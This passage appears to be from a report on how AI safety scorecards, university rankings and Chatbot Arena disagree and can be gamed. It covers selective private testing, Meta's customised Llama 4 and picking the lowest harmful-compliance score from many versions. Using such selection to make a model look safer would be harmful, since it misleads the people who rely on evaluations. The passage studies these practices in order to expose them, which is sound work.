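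Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index's small panel could produce the same effect.

### Sorting the disagreements between AI scorecards

The AI scorecards have too few companies in common for the same statistics, but the three causes still help explain particular disagreements.

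Weights seem to matter little here as well. If AI Lab Watch weighted its seven categories equally, the order would stay the same, except that Meta and xAI would tie. Stein-Perlman could put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by raising the weight for sharing information about risks from 8% to about 23% and shrinking the others in proportion.

Differences in scope explain much more. SaferAI rates the commitments in a company's framework, so it gives Google DeepMind no credit for its safety research. AI Lab Watch does score research, giving Google DeepMind 56% and OpenAI 37%. Without that category, Google DeepMind's overall lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch shrinks from nearly four points to about one.

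The transparency index covers so many subjects that companies can get similar totals for disclosing very different things. The 2025 index had 100 questions, 22 of them in the categories for risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

| Company | Total | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (22) | Other questions (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 21 | 74 |
| Writer | 72 | 15 | 57 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 16 | 30 |
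| Google | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 24 |
| xAI | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The total scores of OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart. But OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards than any other company except IBM, while DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about them. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has twice OpenAI's total score but fewer points on risks and safeguards.

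IBM's results differ most between sources. It got 95 points for transparency, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names it as a signatory. But METR, a group that evaluates AI models, doesn't include IBM among the 12 companies with published frameworks in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though it notes separately that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance.

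The scorecards disagree partly because they cover different things. IBM got all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, but those disclosures have little to do with the Seoul promise. IBM also said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, and a company that builds small models may have less need for a plan for catastrophic risks.

The rest of the disagreement comes from how the scorecards measure. IBM got the transparency index's point for disclosing risk thresholds, the levels at which a company considers a risk too high. Stelling and colleagues apply a much harder test, which looks for a maximum acceptable risk stated as a probability and severity of harm. All 12 of their companies scored below 25% on it. A company can therefore earn the index's yes-or-no point with a statement that SaferAI would rate as weak.

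### When disagreement is informative

When two scores differ because they cover different things, the difference is useful to readers who can see each score separately. IBM discloses a great deal about its models and has no framework on METR's list. An average of the two results would hide both facts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, ranked OpenAI first, with 83% for keeping its 2023 promises. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the transparency index that gave OpenAI 35 points. The two results are compatible, because a company can keep most of its promises to a government and still tell the public little about its training data.

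Disagreement is more likely to be noise when scorers answer the same question from the same evidence. Two members of the transparency index's team scored every indicator independently in 2025. They disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or about 11 points per company, and settled each case by discussion. That much disagreement is a reason not to read much into the order of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which finished within four points of each other.

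Some of the apparent noise between scorecards comes from their different dates. Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies had published something about this, in some cases because the index's team had asked.

Combining several scorecards can reduce noise if their errors are independent, but AI scorecards often use the same documents and sometimes the same people. Forcing them all to use one method wouldn't solve the problem either. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for firms to manipulate and discourage better ones. They also think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement between them.

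### Disclosure as a stand-in for safety

Agreement between scorecards can also mislead. Mistral got 18 points for transparency, had no framework on METR's list and came last in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. All three results partly reflect how little Mistral has published, so they are not fully separate findings. The transparency index and AI Lab Watch rank five companies in the same order, which may also reflect how much each company publishes. SaferAI's ratings depend on documents too, and Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

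The transparency index awards points for disclosure, whatever the results show, and isn't meant to measure safety. IBM earned a point for publishing its model's results for seven kinds of harm, including deception and violence. The scores were between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better, but IBM would have earned the same point if they had been terrible.

Disclosure does more for safety when outsiders can use it to prove a company wrong. In the index's 2025 edition, IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. IBM earned one point for this, the same as for publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did.

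## How universities and reputations respond to rankings

The transparency index works as its makers hoped when a company publishes its risk tests to earn a point. University rankings have also changed the data they are built on, often for the worse. Some universities have submitted wrong figures or paid famous researchers to list them as an employer. Reputation scores can follow earlier ranks even without cheating, because the academics who answer reputation surveys have seen the rankings.

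### Columbia's figures

U.S. News & World Report, formerly a news magazine, has ranked American colleges since the 1980s. Columbia University started in 18th place in 1988 and had reached 2nd by the 2022 edition, level with Harvard and MIT. A survey of college officials made up 20% of the score, and the other 80% came from numbers that the colleges collected themselves. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked Columbia's numbers against what the university had published elsewhere or told the government. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, found these differences:

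| Measure | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8%, shared with other class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | part of the same 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with a PhD or other top degree in their field | 3% | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
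| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

To estimate class sizes, Thaddeus made a spreadsheet of courses from Columbia's online directory. The directory doesn't show which graduate courses include undergraduates, so he calculated the figures once with all of those courses and once with none, which gave the two ends of each range.

The figure for full-time faculty was the easiest to check. Columbia reported 173 part-time faculty outside its medical school to U.S. News and 1,662 to the federal government. The government publishes its figures, so U.S. News could have compared the two.

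Another 10% of the score depended on spending per student. Columbia reported to the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and $1.2 billion for patient care, a category that did not appear in the government report. The two sets of accounts follow different rules, so the gap doesn't prove an error. But New York University, which also treats patients, did not count patient care as instruction.

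Columbia's graduation rate was accurate but left out many of its students. Over 30% of its new undergraduates in 2020 had transferred from other colleges, and U.S. News excludes transfer students from the rate. Including them lowers Columbia's six-year rate from 96% to 92%, and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th. A college can therefore protect its score by waiting to admit students who are less likely to graduate until they can enter as transfers.

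Every discrepancy in the table favoured Columbia. This could have happened without anyone falsifying the data, because staff have less reason to recheck a flattering number than a damaging one. Thaddeus also found that all of the top ten universities seemed to break the rules by leaving out graduate students when they calculated students per faculty member. Colleges that followed the rules looked worse by comparison.

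In July 2022, U.S. News removed Columbia's rank because the university had not substantiated some of its data, according to The Hill's *Columbia University no longer submitting data to US News college ranking*. That September, Columbia conceded two of Thaddeus's points, saying in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for class size and faculty degrees. *Columbia University drops on 'Best Colleges' ranking* reported the new figures as 57% for small classes and 95.3% for faculty degrees. The class-size figure was even lower than Thaddeus's estimate, though it was for a later term.

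U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th. Columbia had not submitted data for that edition, so its fall of 16 places doesn't show the effect of correcting the errors. Thaddeus thought the new rank was as meaningless as the old one. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions* (2022) quotes him telling a reporter that it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

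Columbia left the undergraduate ranking in 2023. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, about $273 each if all 22,000 applied. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia settles class action lawsuit over its submission of incorrect data* (2025) notes that the settlement did not require Columbia to admit wrongdoing, though the university said it regretted "deficiencies in prior reporting".

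### Reed College's missing figures

Reed, a small college in Oregon, stopped answering the U.S. News survey in 1995 because it thought the ranking method was hopelessly flawed. U.S. News kept ranking it, and by the college's account, it fell from the top ten to the bottom quarter within a year.

In 2019 three Reed College students, Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du, tried to work out what rank Reed would have had under the method U.S. News published. *A True Lie about Reed College* used as much data as they could get from a federal database that colleges must report to. They fitted statistical models that predicted the U.S. News scores of liberal arts colleges, then applied the models to Reed.

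| Edition | Score from U.S. News | Predicted score | 95% prediction interval | Rank from U.S. News | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 72 | 66 to 77 | 54 | 37 |
| 2019 | 60 | 77 | 71 to 82 | 90 | 36 |

The 2009 result is weak evidence. Reed's score was only one point outside the interval, and about one of the 25 colleges in that test would be expected to fall outside a 95% interval by chance. The 2019 score was 11 points too low, which is much less likely to be due to chance. The students also found a likely cause. U.S. News ranked Reed 169th of 173 for financial resources, although Reed spent $54,566 per student, more than the $47,956 spent by Earlham College, which ranked 50th. The students calculated that Reed should have ranked 30th.

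It is less clear whether U.S. News was punishing Reed for not reporting data. In *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, an article in Reed's own magazine, Lydgate (2019) called the gap a penalty and noted that St. John's College in Maryland rose from 123rd to 56th in the year it began to cooperate. But the students found no general penalty. Berea College had not reported data in 2009 either, and its score was close to the prediction. So few colleges refused to report, though, that the study could hardly have detected a general penalty. U.S. News called the analysis inaccurate and then moved Reed up to 63rd, according to Reed College's *The Ominous Cracks in the US News College Ranking System*.

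When a college doesn't report a figure, whoever compiles the ranking has to estimate it. A low estimate pushes colleges to report their data, but makes the ranking wrong about those that refuse. A generous estimate would let colleges hide bad figures.

### Professors for a week or two a year

A university can also raise its rank by adding highly cited researchers to its staff. The Shanghai ranking based 20% of a university's score on how many of its researchers were on a list of the most highly cited. Many universities had only a few, so adding a few dozen could make a large difference.

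In 2011 the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee described in *Science* how King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah was recruiting highly cited researchers. It offered the Harvard astronomer Robert Kirshner $72,000 a year for a part-time post that required only a week or two on campus, and even that was somewhat flexible. In return, Kirshner would have had to add King Abdulaziz as a second affiliation on the list of highly cited researchers. More than 60 scientists on the list had signed similar contracts. Some defended the arrangement as real collaboration, and a rich university may reasonably pay for outside expertise. But these part-time posts counted in the ranking as evidence of the university's own research strength.

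The recruits also listed King Abdulaziz on their papers, which helped it in rankings based on publications. The university came seventh in mathematics in the first U.S. News global ranking, in 2014.

The company that compiled the list replaced it in 2014, and the makers of the Shanghai ranking decided to count only each researcher's main affiliation on the new one. Hazelkorn and Gibson (2016), in *Another Year, Another Methodology*, report that the new list had 3,000 names instead of 6,000 and that the switch caused no great upsets in the ranking. Counting only main affiliations made them more valuable. In 2023 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that Saudi universities were paying researchers in Spain to name a Saudi institution as their main employer.

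Clarivate, which now publishes the list, has since tightened its checks on affiliations.

### Alexandria and the citation cartels

In 2010 Times Higher Education published its first ranking without QS. Alexandria University in Egypt came 147th overall and fourth for citations, ahead of Harvard and Stanford. Its citation score came mostly from one author, Mohamed El Naschie, who had published more than 300 papers in a physics journal he edited.

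The ranking averaged citations adjusted for field and year, as the Leiden Ranking also did. In a field where citations accumulate slowly, a recent paper may need only a handful to score many times the world average. Alexandria published far fewer papers than Harvard, so one prolific author could shift its average a lot, as George Sheldrick's paper later did for Göttingen. Crystallographers around the world had used Sheldrick's programs, whereas El Naschie could add citations to his earlier papers by writing new ones.

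Citing oneself is the simplest way to raise a citation count, but it is easy to detect. In a citation cartel, several researchers or journals cite one another instead. Douglas Arnold and Kristine Fowler described a suspicious case in *Nefarious Numbers* (2011). A journal of nonlinear science had the highest impact factor in applied mathematics, and its editor-in-chief had cited its recent papers 243 times in 2008. Another board member had cited them 114 times, and El Naschie, a regional editor, had cited them 58 times. Together, the three supplied 29% of the citations counted in the journal's impact factor. In a respected journal that Arnold and Fowler used for comparison, the three most frequent citers contributed 15 citations in total, and none was an editor.

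Researchers in a small specialty have to cite one another because nobody else works on the subject, so heavy citation within a group is not proof of a cartel. The strongest evidence in this case was that the editors, who could benefit from the impact factor, also decided what the journal published.

Times Higher Education changed its citation measure several times, but odd results kept appearing. In *Seven modest suggestions for Times Higher*, Holmes (2019) mocked the measure for presenting unexpected universities, such as Alexandria, Tokyo Metropolitan and Anglia Ruskin, as world-class. Ross, Times Higher Education's chief data officer, later accepted in *World University Rankings 2024* that critics had been right about some of these results.

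### The Times changes for 2028

The 2024 edition cut the weight of average citations from 30% to 15% and gave the difference to three other measures of research quality. One is based on a university's paper at the 75th percentile, which a single famous paper can't move. Another counts papers among the 10% most cited. The third, called research influence, gives more weight to citations from influential papers, so citations from obscure papers by colleagues count for less.

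In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announced that the 2028 edition would cap self-citations and adjust the research quality measures. The likely adjustment, made public in November, would halve the weight of average citations again and raise each of the other three measures from 5% to 7.5%, according to Jung's *THE weighs halving citation impact share to 7.5% in 2028 rankings* (2026). Times Higher Education is still testing the proposal and asking universities for their views.

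Suppose one extraordinary paper raises a university's citation score by 40 points. That increase would have added 12 points to the university's overall score before 2024, adds 6 now, and would add 3 under the proposal. But the four measures together would still make up 30% of the overall score, so universities would have as much reason as before to seek more citations for many papers at once.

Capping self-citations is milder than excluding them all. Writing for Times Higher Education, Baty (2025) argued in *Protecting the integrity of university rankings* that removing all self-citations would penalise researchers who develop an idea over a series of papers. The invented example below compares the two approaches for two universities with 10,000 citations each. The cap limits self-citations to 20% of the citations counted.

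| | Self-citations | Counted under a ban | Counted under a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary university | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| University that cites itself heavily | 4,000 | 6,000 | 7,500 |

The cap removes none of the ordinary university's citations and a quarter of the second university's. But if the second university replaced 3,000 of its self-citations with citations from a partner university, and cited the partner as often in return, the cap would remove none of those 3,000. Baty treats such cartels as part of the same problem and says that Times Higher Education looks for universities with unusual patterns, including many retractions or papers in discontinued journals.

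The proposed weights would also help some countries more than others. Times Higher Education's president for the Asia-Pacific region told an audience in Seoul that the change would benefit Korea, whose universities do poorly on average citations. That doesn't count against the change, because an average that depends on one or two papers is a poor measure in any country. But universities can work out how each option would affect their own rank before they respond to the consultation.

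### The Matthew effect

A university can also gain from its rank without doing anything, through the Matthew effect, in which those who already have recognition get more of it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, several of whom said they got too much credit for work they had done with younger colleagues. Merton also describes a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh from which his name was accidentally omitted. A committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it when they learned who had written it.

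Quality is hard to measure, so researchers who study the effect can seldom tell how much of a reputation is deserved.

### How ranks influence reputation surveys

Reputation surveys are especially prone to this effect because respondents judge many institutions they barely know. In the U.S. News survey, presidents, provosts and admissions deans rate other colleges. Reed's students found that this rating was the strongest predictor of a college's total score in both 2009 and 2019. According to Reed's article on the ranking, the president of Rowan University described on a Malcolm Gladwell podcast sending hot sauce to other presidents every year to improve Rowan's rating.

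Nicholas Bowman and Michael Bastedo tested whether published ranks change academics' ratings of universities in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (2011). Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number people hear. The Times world ranking began in 2004, with no earlier edition to serve as an anchor, so they compared its first three editions. Universities that ranked higher in the first edition tended to get better ratings in the next survey of academics, after allowing for their earlier reputation. Ranks in the second edition did not predict changes in ratings in the third.

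This pattern fits anchoring better than the alternative explanation that high-ranked universities were improving and academics noticed. If that were the reason, the second edition's ranks should also have predicted later changes in reputation. Early changes in reputation did not predict later changes in rank, which makes it less likely that reputation influenced rank. But the study covers only three years of one ranking, whose method was still changing.

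A university's position in one ranking may also affect its reputation score in another. The Shanghai ranking uses no survey, but academics who fill in the Times survey may have seen it. Vicente Safón, in *Inter-ranking reputational effects* (2019), found evidence that a university's standing in the Shanghai ranking influenced its later reputation score in the Times. If so, two rankings can agree partly because one has influenced the other, and their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. Safón's evidence is less conclusive than an experiment would be, because a university that improves may rise first in the Shanghai ranking and later in academics' opinions, even if none of them has seen the ranking.

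Surveys now make up about a third of the Times Higher Education score. The top ten universities in the 2027 edition are all American or British, and *World University Rankings 2027* (2026) says "reputational lustre" is protecting the two countries for now.

The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since its reviewers know which company they are grading and can look up its last grade. Anthropic's nearly constant score over three editions could reflect anchoring or steady performance. Chatbot Arena avoids the most direct form of this bias by keeping its answers anonymous, but anyone grading a company's whistleblowing policy or legal structure will inevitably find out which company it is.

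### Applicants just above and below the line

The clearest evidence that success itself brings further success comes from research grants. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhDs. Reviewers scored the applications, and the funding council funded those above a cutoff set by its budget. Applicants just above the cutoff had almost the same scores as those just below it, so any large difference in their later careers probably came from winning or losing the grant.

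Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also 47% more likely to become professors. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners did better in later competitions because the first grant had helped them achieve more. Part of the gap arose because losing led applicants to apply for further grants less often, so later reviewers' judgments don't explain all of it.

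The study shows that a large gap can grow from a tiny difference in scores, but it concerns people and grants, so it doesn't measure how much a university gains from a higher rank. Many rankings also create cutoffs. A university in 101st place can't advertise that it is in the top 100, even if it scored only a tenth of a point less than the university in 100th place.

### Evidence for a weaker effect

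Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found a much smaller effect of status in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They studied biomedical scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and looked only at papers published before the appointment. The appointment couldn't have improved those papers, so any rise in citations, compared with similar papers by other scientists, had to come from status. Citations rose only slightly and briefly. The effect was larger for scientists who had been less well known and for papers whose quality was harder to judge.

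The two studies are compatible. A researcher can read a paper before citing it, while a funding committee has to guess what an applicant will do. If this explains their different results, status should matter most when people have little other information, as when a dean rates a college on the other side of the country.

Losing can also help some people. In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared scientists who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who narrowly lost. More of the losers left the NIH system, but those who stayed published more high-impact work than the narrow winners. The departure of weaker applicants did not seem to explain the whole difference.

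Some reputation is also deserved. Harvard stayed in Saisana and D'Hombres's top five even when they left out the survey of academics. Hazelkorn and Gibson note that much the same universities rank at or near the top of every ranking. They think this is because all the rankings measure the same wrong things, but the results would also agree if those universities were very good. The Matthew effect is a better explanation for small advantages that persist or grow than for the difference between Harvard and an average university.

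### Repairs and their side effects

The repairs that worked best removed a specific weakness, but they sometimes hurt universities that had done nothing wrong. In 2015 Times Higher Education stopped counting papers with more than 1,000 authors, most of them from particle physics. Such papers collect many citations, and each paper had counted in full for every university involved. Boğaziçi University in Turkey fell from 139th to between 501st and 600th, which Hazelkorn and Gibson attribute to the new rule. The rule ended the distortion from these papers, but it also gave physicists no credit for real work, and a paper with 900 authors still counted in full.

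U.S. News removed class size and faculty degrees from its formula in 2023, so colleges could no longer gain by misreporting them. Columbia had admitted errors in its figures for both. But the ranking also stopped rewarding colleges for keeping classes small, which matters to students. U.S. News could have kept class size in the formula by checking each college's figures against its course directory, but that would have cost much more. Thaddeus had also warned that the growing emphasis on graduation rates would tempt universities to pass students who had not earned their degrees.

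Replacing averages with counts of highly cited papers stopped one extraordinary paper from distorting a university's average, as happened with Göttingen, but a group can still push many papers over the threshold. In 2024, Michele Catanzaro reported in *Science* on Domingo Docampo's analysis of the 1% most cited papers in mathematics. From 2008 to 2010, the University of California, Los Angeles, had 28 such papers, more than any other institution. From 2021 to 2023 it had one, while King Abdulaziz University had 66 and China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics department, had 95.

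Mathematicians cite so little that a small group can lift a paper into the most-cited 1%. Clarivate left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers. Across the other fields, it excluded more than 1,000 candidates over suspected manipulation, about twice as many as the year before.

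## Chatbot Arena and selective testing

Michael Thaddeus could check Columbia's class sizes because the university's course directory was online. Outsiders have much less to check when a company tests many versions of an AI model in private and publishes only the best score, as companies have been able to do on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). Arena's main ranking doesn't measure safety, but its problems with gaming are better documented than those of any other AI leaderboard.

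### Turning votes into ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair to those that met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

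probability that model *i* beats model *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Arena then calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against model B, with no ties. A's strength must be 1.5 times B's, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. On Arena's scale, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

The method can also compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, A's strength is 2.25 times C's, and A should beat C in 69% of votes. That prediction can be wrong if voters compared A and B mostly on mathematics questions, and B and C mostly on requests for poems.

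### The private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, or "battles", from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. Cohere therefore had an interest in the result, though it also had data that most outsiders lack.

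In a sample of battles from early 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models, all tested shortly before the company released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images is included. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. A developer could see how each version scored and did not have to publish any of the results.

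The version of Llama 4 that Meta listed on Arena differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that LeCun said the team used different models for different benchmarks.

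### Why the best of many tries scores too high

Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of the same model. Each copy gets different prompts and voters, so their scores will differ by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that random variation. If the variation follows a normal distribution, any one copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above the model's true strength. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors above the model's true strength.

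The standard error of a model's Arena score is roughly 347 / √*n* points after *n* votes against opponents of similar strength. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
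| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares this to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise because the scores' confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit from the noise.

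The more serious dispute is over the size of the effect. The paper estimates a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Arena's estimate is much better for the effect of luck alone. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

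Real differences between versions can add more. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real and would persist with new votes. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the developer then releases that model, and if Arena's voters want the same things as the people who will use it. Meta did not meet the first condition, because it did not release the customised version of Llama 4 that it tested on Arena.

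On a test with fixed questions, luck matters less because similar versions tend to get the same questions wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that a lead found after 27 related tries needs the same extra margin as one found after 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the versions are. But many leads are too small to trust even if nobody tested privately. Of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed questions, 391 were too close for the data to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

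Even when each developer submits only one model, the top score on a leaderboard is the best of many tries, so the model in first place is usually both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this "winner's curse" for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Two of the 173 models shared the lead with 79.2% each, an estimated 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

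### Who gets the data

Each battle can give a developer a real user's prompt, and sometimes the vote as well. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small company.

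Arena disputed the share for open models, saying it was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

To find out how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

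| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, which, as Arena pointed out, uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment didn't measure Arena scores, though Reiter took the gain to mean that the data could double them. ArenaHard's rankings normally agree closely with Arena's, so human voters would probably have preferred the retrained models too. But that agreement might be weaker for models trained on Arena's data, and nobody has measured the gain with human votes. The MMLU scores suggest that what the models learned was specific to the kind of prompt Arena's users write.

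This resembles the Matthew effect, because a highly rated model appears in more battles, which gives its company more data it can use to improve its models. But the votes are blind, so the company's next model still has to give answers people prefer. It is also unclear how much the largest companies need Arena's data, since their own products bring them far more prompts. How the well-established inequality in data shares affects the ranking is therefore still uncertain.

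### What Arena changed

Arena rejected the charge that it had an unstated policy favouring certain companies. It said that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models, and that any developer could use these rules. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the claim of favouritism. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, so the earlier rules had evidently not made this clear. Singh and colleagues repeated their main findings at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

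The paper made five recommendations. The right-hand column compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives these scores only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No limit except the system's capacity |
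| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for user experience and the leaderboard's integrity |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles between models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This matters because University of Michigan researchers had found the Bradley-Terry model accurate only when models have similar numbers of comparisons, as Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports. But the new weights can't update a retired model's record. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that Arena retired early was tested on very few of them.

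Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has also marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score. If the best of 27 copies scores 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes to them reduces the excess to about 7 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it entirely. But the label doesn't show how many versions the developer tried, and new votes can't correct for a developer choosing a model because it suits Arena's users.

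Arena's finances are another reason to want more disclosure. It began as a university project in 2023, and its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), acknowledges partial support from Google, IBM and Microsoft. It now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June. There is no evidence that customers get better ranks. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, but outsiders can't tell from these which private versions a customer tested and dropped.

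### Which results companies publish

Companies also choose which test results to put in their announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% in only one model's. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

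These figures show that buyers can seldom compare two models on the same published results. This doesn't prove that companies hid bad results, because a new kind of model may need a new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks that leading companies publicise with ten that they don't, and found no statistically significant evidence of gaming. With so few benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

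Outsiders can rarely check a published score against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98% of them only one organisation had reported a result. But the developer was the only source for just 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15% of results from tests of AI agents.

Tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons are harder for outsiders to repeat, partly because the details can be dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in what they disclose about these tests. It recommends that developers announce in advance which results would signal a substantial increase in risk, so that they can't choose the standard after seeing the scores.

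### Choosing what to submit to a safety leaderboard

Selection could make a model look safer in the same way. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that all comply with 10% of harmful requests, and a leaderboard tests each version on its own random sample of 500 requests. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, so the lowest of the 27 measured rates will average just over 7%. If the developer can publish that score alone, the published rate will on average be more than a quarter below the true rate.

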